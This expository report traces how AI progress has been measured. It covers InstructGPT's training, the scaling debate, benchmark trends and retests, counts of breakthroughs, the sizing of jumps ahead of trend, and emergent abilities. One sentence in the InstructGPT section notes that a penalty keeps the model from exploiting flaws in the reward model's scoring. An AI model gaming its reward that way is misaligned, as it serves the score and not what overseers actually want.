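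Mathematical word problems were harder, partly because the model had to give the answer at once. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however difficult the question. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it refer back to earlier results. Later editions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describe two methods from 2022 for getting a model to do this. Chain-of-thought prompting includes worked solutions in the prompt's examples. The other method uses no examples and adds only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Without further training, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved about 18% of a set of school word problems with ordinary examples and 57% with worked ones.

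In June 2022 Google combined these methods in Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of problems from American school competitions. The best published result had been 6.9%, and forecasters had expected a far lower score for that year. PaLM itself scored 8.8%. The extra training and writing out the steps raised this to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from generating many solutions and choosing the most common final answer, which helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Minerva used no calculator, and nothing checked its reasoning, so it reached some correct answers through faulty steps.

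### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

A model trained to continue text doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. Given a question, GPT-3 might continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. OpenAI addressed this in three stages with InstructGPT, which it described in March 2022.

First, people wrote good answers to a range of requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that agreed with the rankings. The reward model estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as sigmoid(r_A − r_B), so a 2-point lead for A means an 88% chance that people prefer it. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model so that it couldn't easily exploit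 flaws in the scoring.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Most of GPT-3's knowledge was already in its parameters, and the new training made it much easier to elicit, so the preference doesn't mean that the smaller model had more knowledge.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It was a modest technical advance. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3, and used nearly the same three training stages, but with conversations instead of single requests. Trainers wrote both sides of some of these conversations. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, correct itself and turn down some harmful requests.

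The change in use was much larger. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, but mainly to programmers and people willing to work out a suitable prompt. People could use ChatGPT by typing a question in ordinary language into a web browser, and more than a million signed up within five days. ChatGPT is hard to classify as an architecture milestone under this report's definitions, and the clearest gains in capability came earlier, with GPT-3, Codex and Minerva. A list of breakthroughs based on public attention would show a sudden jump in November 2022, even though test scores had been rising for more than two years.

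### The dispute over scaling

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, a group of researchers noted that doubling the size of a model had raised the best score on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5%, and concluded that much more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 soon raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. Size alone accounted for less than half of this gain, since GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples in the prompt. Examples added another ten points but lowered the smallest version's score by almost 20, so the ability to use them also depended on size.

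The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in Nautilus that March. He began with Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus replied that by 2022 it had not replaced a single one. He was right, and radiologists were still reading scans in 2026, increasingly with AI's help. But in the same spring, Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, reported systems that detected lung cancer at least as well as trained radiologists. Hinton's forecast mixed this kind of capability milestone, matching a doctor on one kind of scan, with replacing the doctor, which also depends on the rest of the job.

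Some parts of Marcus's argument about language models have held up better than others. One part, which he later defended in Fortune (2025), was that the quantities in the scaling laws don't measure understanding. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a lower loss might not bring better results on useful tasks. In practice it usually did, although it was hard to predict from the loss which abilities would appear and when.

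He also suggested that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns. If he meant that each further increase in compute reduces loss by less, this had been true from the start, because loss follows a power law. If he was predicting that progress would soon stall, he was wrong. DeepMind published Chinchilla in the same month as the essay, Minerva followed in June and GPT-4 the following year, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics.

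Marcus's claim that progress would need new techniques has held up better. He cites the models that use more computation on each answer, which became prominent from late 2024. These came largely from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and not from larger pretraining runs alone. He had also recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods (programs that follow explicit rules), and models that run code or send proofs to a checker do something like this. But such systems are still built around a large pretrained transformer, so they extended the approach he criticised more than they replaced it.

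In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. This claim is weaker than the one in the title, and harder to test because researchers don't agree on what counts as general intelligence.

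## From 2013: Reading the pace from benchmark scores

As deep learning spread, researchers began to collect test scores from many fields to see how fast AI was advancing. The scores rose a great deal, but whether progress sped up or slowed down often depends on the units used to measure it. Some published gains also disappeared when researchers compared old and new methods under equal conditions.

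### Grace's six fields

Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathered performance records from six areas of computing for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She hoped the speed at which people improve algorithms would suggest how fast a future AI might improve itself. The table gives her main estimates, with chess and Go listed separately.

| Field | Pace | Part due to hardware |
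|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year | Little, as the computers barely changed |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | One handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | No single figure | About half |
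| Mixed integer programming (optimisation with whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubles each year | None, as all versions apparently ran on the same computers |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Overall, Grace estimated that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from faster hardware, or a third to a half of the two combined.

The rates in the table have no common unit, and Grace pointed out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on another. For example, a chess program needs to run about six times faster to search one level deeper in the tree of moves. If it becomes 36 times faster, it examines 36 times as many positions but searches only two levels deeper.

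A change in the test can also look like a change in pace. A Swedish ranking of chess programs shows almost no progress from 2007 to 2012 except for one jump at the end of 2008. The organisers had just moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and a much stronger program took the lead at the same time. Two other rankings also show a jump even though their hardware stayed the same, so the new computers explain only part of it.

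Grace also warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improved fastest. One researcher chose a set of satisfiability problems to illustrate rapid progress, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Solving times fell by an average of only 19% a year on problems that competition organisers had chosen in advance. That average combines 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 with 36% a year between 2009 and 2011, and three contests are too few to tell acceleration from ordinary variation.

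In machine learning, the best reported accuracy at parsing English rose only from 90% in 1992 to about 93% in 2008. Grace, writing a year after AlexNet, noted that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. But most of her data predate deep learning, so her conclusion that progress is fairly smooth from year to year applies to earlier methods.

### The trackers of 2017

Four years later, two organisations set out to track AI continuously. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wanted to know the "ratio of hype to real progress" so that it could judge which legal and safety questions were becoming urgent. Its tracker, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* by Eckersley and Nasser, collected results from blogs, specialised websites, review articles and research papers, and grouped them by problem, such as recognising images, and metric, such as the error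 rate on ImageNet. Other researchers could add results, but the EFF stopped updating the tracker after 2017.

The AI Index, which Stanford University launched in November 2017, has lasted much longer. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, complained that people were "flying blind" in discussions of AI, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. Computerworld counted 18 metrics in the first edition. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and investment, from technical performance. An experimental "Vibrancy Index" combined trends from universities and industry, but it measured the field's liveliness, which can rise without any system getting better.

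### ImageNet on two scales

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin compared trends in games, images, speech and language. She concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing, because accuracy on ImageNet had risen steeply in 2012 and then levelled off. She later added a correction, noting that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as systems approach it. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, she wrote, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, with a break in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

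This can be checked with the EFF tracker's figures. The tracker lists VGG for 2014, but the table below uses the error of GoogLeNet, which won that year. The logarithm is base 2, so a gain of 1 in the last column means the error halved.

| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in points | −log₂ of error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 1.83 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.3 | 2.61 | 0.65 |
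| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 3.09 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.1 | 3.91 | 0.82 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 4.81 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 5.06 | 0.25 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 5.47 | 0.41 |

In percentage points, AlexNet's year stands out and the gains then mostly shrink. On the logarithmic scale, the largest gains came in 2014 and 2015, and 2012 looks more like the start of a faster period than a single leap. Yearly gains on this scale range from 0.13 to 0.90 halvings of the error, so "roughly linear" is a generous description. The pace dropped at the end on both scales, with the logarithmic gain falling from about 0.7 halvings a year from 2012 to 2015 to 0.33 in the last two contests.

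The logarithm has a practical meaning, because a system with half the error rate handles twice as many images between mistakes. It also has no ceiling if every label is right. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, so that even a perfect system scores an error of 2%. A system that cuts its real mistakes from 4% to 2% then lowers its measured error only from 6% to 4%, a gain of 0.58 instead of 1. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the slowdown in 2016 and 2017.

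Other slowdowns remain when progress is counted in halvings of the error rate. On MNIST, the best error rate fell from about 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% in 2003, but the next halving took until 2013. Parsing error fell by little more than half a halving in 16 years.

Constantin also found no clear sign that deep learning had improved on the earlier trend in language tasks. That was a fair reading of the scores she had in January 2017, before the transformer, GPT and BERT.

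### The time to reach human level

In a popular Our World in Data chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, AI systems appear to reach human level on new benchmarks ever sooner. The chart uses data from *Plotting Progress in AI* (Kiela, Thrush and colleagues, 2023) and sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result at −100. On ImageNet, the first winner had an accuracy of 71.8% and the usual human figure is 94.9%, so AlexNet's 83.6% becomes −49, about halfway to human level. Because every line starts at −100, a benchmark on which the first system was 5 points behind people looks as hard as one on which it was 50 points behind.

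On her blog, Reshmi Ghosh lists approximate times from a benchmark's release to human-level scores. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Released | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3 |
| SQuAD | 2016 | 2 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 4 |
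| GSM8K | 2021 | 2 |
| GPQA | 2023 | 1 |

The three years given for ImageNet seems too low. Systems passed the human error rate of 5.1% in 2015, three years after AlexNet but six after the dataset's release and five after the first contest. With this corrected, most of the decline is between the two oldest benchmarks and the rest. The three language tests released from 2016 to 2019 took 1.6 years on average, while the three later ones took 2.3. *Dynatask* (2022) draws a similar contrast between several years for MNIST, ImageNet and the speech test Switchboard, and about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The list supports the claim that benchmarks fall faster than they did before 2016, but not that the pace has kept increasing since.

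Even the older decline arises partly because such a list includes only benchmarks on which a system has already reached human level. In 2026, a benchmark released in 2023 can have taken at most three years to get there, while one from 1998 can have taken up to 28. If every benchmark were equally likely to take anything from 1 to 20 years, whatever its release date, the recent entries would still show shorter times because the slow ones would not be on the list yet.

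Human baselines also make the pace hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that computers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, three more to reach a trained one, and had spent at least five years above that by 2020. The first stage is counted from 1998 and LeNet, a network for reading handwriting, so it doesn't measure attempts at ImageNet itself. The untrained level is the median of only five people, who scored between 74% and 89%. In the ImageNet contest, systems beat the lowest of these scores in 2011, the median in 2012 and the highest in 2014. The trained level is just as uncertain, since systems passed one of the contest's two trained annotators in 2013 and the better one in 2015. Baselines also differ between tests. GPQA's comes from people who have or are working towards doctorates in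 the subject, while SQuAD's comes from crowd workers, so passing GPQA's in one year is a greater achievement than passing SQuAD's in two.

Critics also object that designers choose tests that look nearly solvable. Designers have some reason to do this, since a test on which every system scores zero can't be used to rank them. But the objection doesn't fit GLUE, whose designers thought that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". *Dynabench* (2021) notes that GLUE still saturated within a year. It also cites extensive evidence that the top systems lacked the language ability their scores suggested, so a faster rise to the human score doesn't necessarily show that systems reached human ability sooner.

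Another objection is that effort has also risen. According to the AI Index, as summarised by Stanford News (2017), investment in AI start-ups grew sixfold between 2000 and 2017, and academic publishing in AI grew ninefold in about 20 years. More teams submitting results more often will reach any given score earlier, even if each team contributes no more than before. The higher pace is still real, but it could fall if money and attention stopped growing.

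### How benchmarks stagnate and saturate

Famous benchmarks are a small and unusual sample. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked at 3,765 image and language benchmarks using Papers With Code, a public collection of results. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with their first results in 2018, the most-used 22% accounted for as many papers as all the others combined.

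For the 654 benchmarks with enough results, Ott and colleagues drew 1,079 curves of record scores (some benchmarks use several measures) and had a neural network sort them by shape:

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

The sorting can't separate saturation from stagnation, or from a loss of interest among researchers, because it rescales every curve to run from its own lowest value to its highest.

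The same problem affects their measure of individual gains, which divides each gain by the total improvement so far. Suppose that successive records are 60, 62 and 70. The second gain is 8 of 10 points, or 80% of the improvement. If someone later scores 90, the same 8 points become 27%, so a burst can look smaller in hindsight.

With that limitation, the large gains in language clustered around 2018 and 2019, when GPT and BERT appeared, while those in vision followed no simple pattern. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on particular tasks is unpredictable and prone to sudden bursts. This is hard to reconcile with Grace's smooth curves, but missing data may exaggerate the bursts. If Papers With Code omits several small steps in a row, the next recorded result looks like one large step. From a sample of papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that it held only a third of record results.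 The sample included just 14 papers with such results, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, but its accuracy gains were already shrinking by the time they wrote. AI Index (2021) reported that performance was levelling off on some of the largest vision benchmarks, while language systems were improving faster than the benchmarks used to test them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, the best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. That gain is tiny on a logarithmic scale too, although the wrong labels that Volkov's team later found make scores this high hard to interpret.

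### A new test for ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been comparing systems on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, so some of the apparent progress might have come from keeping changes that happened to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, collecting photographs of about the same age from Flickr and paying people on the same online marketplace to check them. The table shows how often each system's first guess was right.

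| System | Original images | New images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, without deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG, 19 layers with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| Residual network, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best system tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every system did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. The improvement from AlexNet to PNASNet was 26.4 points on the original test and 28.2 on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their networks to the old images, the newest networks should have lost the most. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with about 1.7 extra points on the new images for each extra point on the old ones.

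Recht and colleagues equate the accuracy lost in their retest with about five years of progress, because the best system's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014. This compares a 2018 system on harder images with older systems on easier ones. AlexNet lost just as much accuracy, so the retest lowers the estimated accuracy of every system but barely changes the estimated pace of progress.

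The cause was probably the choice of images. Accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test when the team kept only the photographs that the most workers had matched to their category, and about 12 points lower when the team chose photographs to match the original level of agreement. In 2020 researchers at MIT argued that noise in the workers' votes had made this second selection harder than intended, and that correcting for it removed most of the drop. Either way, the method of selecting correctly labelled photographs changed accuracy by 14 points, far more than the margin in the disputes over "human-level" accuracy on ImageNet.

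Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model to show why the ranking might survive. Each system has a skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative normal curve. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and if skill is one unit higher, it is 84%. Harder images lower every system's accuracy but don't change the order of their skills. The model also gives another way around the ceiling that misled Constantin, since skill can keep rising as accuracy approaches 100%. Recht and colleagues did not present it as the true explanation, but indexes that combine many benchmarks later used a similar idea.

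### Old methods under equal conditions

The ImageNet retest compared finished systems, but research papers usually make the narrower claim that a new method beats the older ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested such claims in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to images of the same thing. A shop can use such a network to find products that resemble a customer's photograph.

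Many papers reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006, and almost 50% higher than that of the triplet loss, another early rule. Musgrave and colleagues trained 14 methods with the same network and the same kind of image processing. They tuned each method with equal thoroughness on data separate from the test set and averaged ten runs of each. The table gives the share of images whose nearest neighbour showed the same kind of bird, car or product.

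| Images | Network before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The 2006 method scored highest on the bird collection. On the other two, the best method from 2018 or 2019 gained three or four points, a real improvement but far less than a doubling.

Musgrave and colleagues traced the inflated claims to several habits. Some papers combined a new method with a better network and compared it with older methods that used a weaker network. Many copied poor scores for the older methods from a 2016 paper. That paper had used only a small part of the available image pairs and triplets, and had set one constant of the triplet loss about ten times too high. Most papers also chose their settings by looking at the test results, so part of each reported gain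 may have come from tuning to the test data.

Musgrave and colleagues cite similar critiques of research on recommendation systems, information retrieval, generative adversarial networks and neural network pruning. Such studies tend to examine fields where someone already suspects a problem, so they don't show how common inflated gains are across machine learning.

The systems themselves were still improving. Before any metric learning, GoogLeNet found the right kind of bird for 41.1% of images, and a later version with batch normalisation found it for 51.1%. That ten-point gain came from a better general-purpose network trained on ImageNet. People searching for similar images in 2019 did get better results than in 2006, but the papers on metric learning had credited their own methods with much of the improvement that came from elsewhere.

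## 2015 to 2020: Counting breakthroughs and sizing jumps

Benchmark scores measure how well systems perform, but not how many new ideas those systems required. In the late 2010s, some researchers tried to count the ideas, while others looked for results far ahead of an earlier trend. The counts depend heavily on who makes the list and when. Jumps are easier to measure, but their size depends on the unit. AlexNet's jump, for example, equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier pace.

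### Counting insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published an interactive model for estimating when AI research might be complete. The model assumes that progress depends on insights, meaning advances in understanding that let systems do more without more resources. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI. According to a review of such models by Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on the field, a discovery qualified if it was at least as significant as the LSTM, the recurrent network of 1997. The group then fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, which implies a constant number per year.

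The user supplies a guess at f, the fraction of all the necessary insights that researchers have already found. If they found n insights in T years, the full set is n/f, and n(1 − f)/f are still missing. At n/T a year, finding the rest takes

T × (1 − f)/f years.

From 1945 to 2018 is 73 years. A user who thinks 90% of the insights are known gets 8 more years, one who thinks half are known gets 73, and one who thinks a tenth are known gets 657. The number of insights, n, cancels out as long as the line starts near zero in 1945. The list then contributes only the claim that the rate has been steady, and the answer depends almost entirely on the user's guess.

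The model also accepts a probability distribution for f instead of a single guess. Epoch AI's summary gives a 4% chance of general or transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. When Epoch's staff averaged five forecasting models, they gave this one 3% of the weight. They pointed out that the rate could fall if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or rise as more people and money enter the field.

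A constant count is also weak evidence of constant progress, because every insight counts equally. An idea as widely used as backpropagation adds no more to the total than one that barely matches the LSTM. Ten minor insights in one decade and ten major ones in the next would look like a steady pace.

### Choosing notable models

Epoch AI keeps a list of its own, which consists of trained models instead of ideas. It marks a model as notable if it meets any of these conditions:

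- The model has more than 5,000 citations.
- Training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually because it held the record on a recognised benchmark.
- It was historically significant to a similar degree.
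- Epoch's staff consider it equally notable for another reason.

The two approaches treat early AI differently. Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines with a learning neural network, but leaves out a theoretical work on the same kind of system because that work didn't involve training a model. The theory would fit better than the machine on a list of insights.

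Epoch's conditions also become easier to meet as the field grows, because there are more papers that might cite a model and more benchmarks on which it can set a record. The number of notable models could therefore rise every year even if each new one advanced the field less than the last.

Hindsight shapes both kinds of list. In June 2026, Epoch's database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Epoch took the older ones mainly from textbooks and reviews, which tend to cover work that later researchers built on, so the many approaches that led nowhere are missing. The ranking of successes can also change. A list of breakthroughs written in 2008 would probably have given deep belief networks a leading place, but by 2016 rectified units and skip connections had a better claim to it.

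Recent breakthroughs are hard to count because important work may not look important yet. In late 2018, the essay *Thoughts on short timelines* argued against a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years. It said that ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time if general intelligence were close. Some people considered AlphaGo ground-breaking, it noted, but the match against Lee Sedol was already more than two years old and nothing comparable seemed to have happened since. By then the transformer was more than a year old, and GPT and BERT had both come out that year. A reader later commented that GPT-2 and the transformer did seem to be "a discontinuous jump in capabilities".

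The essay's judgement was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Its subject was steps towards general intelligence, such as a program that learned one game and could then play many others, and the transformer's importance outside translation was not yet clear. But because the importance of an advance may not be obvious at first, a gap in the list after 2016 was poor evidence of a slowdown.

### Moving the threshold

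The citation threshold for inclusion can also change. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier statement of the rules, required more than 1,000 citations instead of 5,000, and the organisation's data page, *AI models*, also requires more than 1,000. A higher threshold excludes more of the recent models, which have had less time to collect citations.

Even a fixed bar can mislead. The blog post *Question 5: The timeline hyperparameter* proposes forecasting general AI by estimating how many major breakthroughs remain and whether the gaps between them are shrinking. A commenter replied with an invented example in which each discovery is half as large as the one before but arrives after a shorter wait:

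| Discovery | Time | Gap since the last | Size | Size divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 137/60 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 49/20 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

The gaps between discoveries keep shrinking, but the knowledge gained per unit of time falls from 1 to 0.5 by the fourth discovery. Someone who counts only discoveries of size 1/16 or more will see five breakthroughs arriving faster and faster. Then the field seems to stop suddenly, because the sixth is too small to count. If they lower the threshold to 1/32, progress appears to accelerate again, and they still miss the slowdown in knowledge gained.

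The commenter added that the same thing happens more gradually if each discovery is 99% as large as the last. This is eventually true, but with the same gaps between discoveries, the knowledge gained per unit of time would rise for about the first hundred discoveries before falling. Smaller discoveries slow a field down only if their size shrinks faster than their frequency grows, and a count measures only the frequency.

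### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, measured how far results lay above the earlier trend in technologies ranging from sailing ships to superconductors. It did this to judge how likely AI is to advance abruptly. This method doesn't require deciding which results belong on a list.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with an example. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that pace. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once doesn't count as a jump.

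The researchers calculate the earlier pace as the average between two chosen points, usually assuming that progress was either linear or exponential. They report jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at that pace, and call those of a hundred years or more large. If they judge that the earlier trend was too irregular for anyone to be surprised by the new result, they do not call the jump "robust".

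A result needs at least two earlier points for comparison, and AlexNet had exactly two, the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011. The winning error rates were 28.19%, 25.77% and then AlexNet's 16.42%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in three units, and the steps work out like this:

| Unit | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Jump, after subtracting one year |
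|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.42 | 9.35 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1/error (images per mistake) | 0.33 | 2.21 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years. It considers the last two units more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the three figures reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

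All of these figures are fragile because the trend is short. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet's jump, measured in images per mistake, would have been 11.5 years, enough to pass the threshold. If it had been one point lower, the jump would have been about 3 years. A one-point change in a single 2011 result therefore affects the answer more than the choice of unit does.

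Sarah Constantin's *Performance trends in AI* (2017) listed image recognition among the fields where deep learning brought a discontinuous jump. This is consistent with AI Impacts, because a lead of three to six years is a jump in the ordinary sense, though small compared with the cases AI Impacts was looking for. After AlexNet, the error rate also kept falling at the faster pace until 2015.

### Chess and Go

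Chess shows less sign of sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the Swedish ranking of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008, part of which came from the faster computers that Grace had already identified. But the ranking only covers programs run on standard hardware, so it leaves out Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which ran on special chips. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, so Deep Blue's famous victory in 1997 was part of a long period of improvement.

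For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, put the same climb at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. Grace chose that year partly because of AlphaGo Zero's lopsided win over the version that had beaten Ke Jie. AI Impacts did not work out how many years AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, but a rough figure is possible. By Grace's 2013 estimate, Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year. Silver and colleagues, in the 2016 AlphaGo paper, treated 230 Elo points as roughly one amateur rank, or about one stone. They rated Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, at 1,929 and tested AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware:

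| AlphaGo's graphics chips | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at one stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |

AlphaGo was barely ahead of schedule when it ran on one graphics chip, but about five years ahead on the hardware it used against Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee Sedol a few months later had an Elo rating of 3,739, which would put it almost eight years ahead. That figure probably overstates its lead, because a stone is worth more Elo points among stronger players.

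Experts disagreed in much the same way at the time. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the Fan Hui result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage himself thought it less surprising given the extra hardware, data and effort. He also plotted AlphaGo's ratings against its hardware, and Constantin concluded from his graph that exponential growth in hardware had brought at most linear gains in Elo. In the table, using 22 times as many graphics chips adds 250 points. But hardware was not the only cause of the gains, because AlphaGo's neural networks allowed it to make such good use of graphics chips.

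### How common large jumps are

AlexNet's advance looks small beside the largest jumps in other technologies. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable equaled 2,085 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a short message.

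| | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Total jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 20 | 88 |
| Jumps of a hundred years or more | 15 | 39 |
| Robust jumps of a hundred years or more | 12 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, which made up only 1.4% of new data points in the sample. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general.

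AI Impacts found large jumps more often in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features had a jump of a hundred years or more, but none of the six trends in product performance did. Six trends is a small sample, but the contrast makes sense because engineers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, while doing the whole job better usually requires several improvements at once.

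The assumed shape of a trend can matter even more than it did for AlexNet. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, the steeper curve that the size of British warships had been following.

Some jumps began a period of faster progress, as AlexNet did. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who treated such a jump as a one-off would underestimate later progress.

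### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Researchers later studied a related kind of jump, between one size of large language model and the next. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Examples included GPT-3's arithmetic and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed at the second task, but the largest version of PaLM did better than chance.

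In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump, as when GPT-3's sums counted only if every digit was right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, a whole answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L:

| Accuracy per token | Average errors in five tokens | Five-token answers fully right | Ten-token answers fully right |
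|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |

The number of errors falls steadily, but the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

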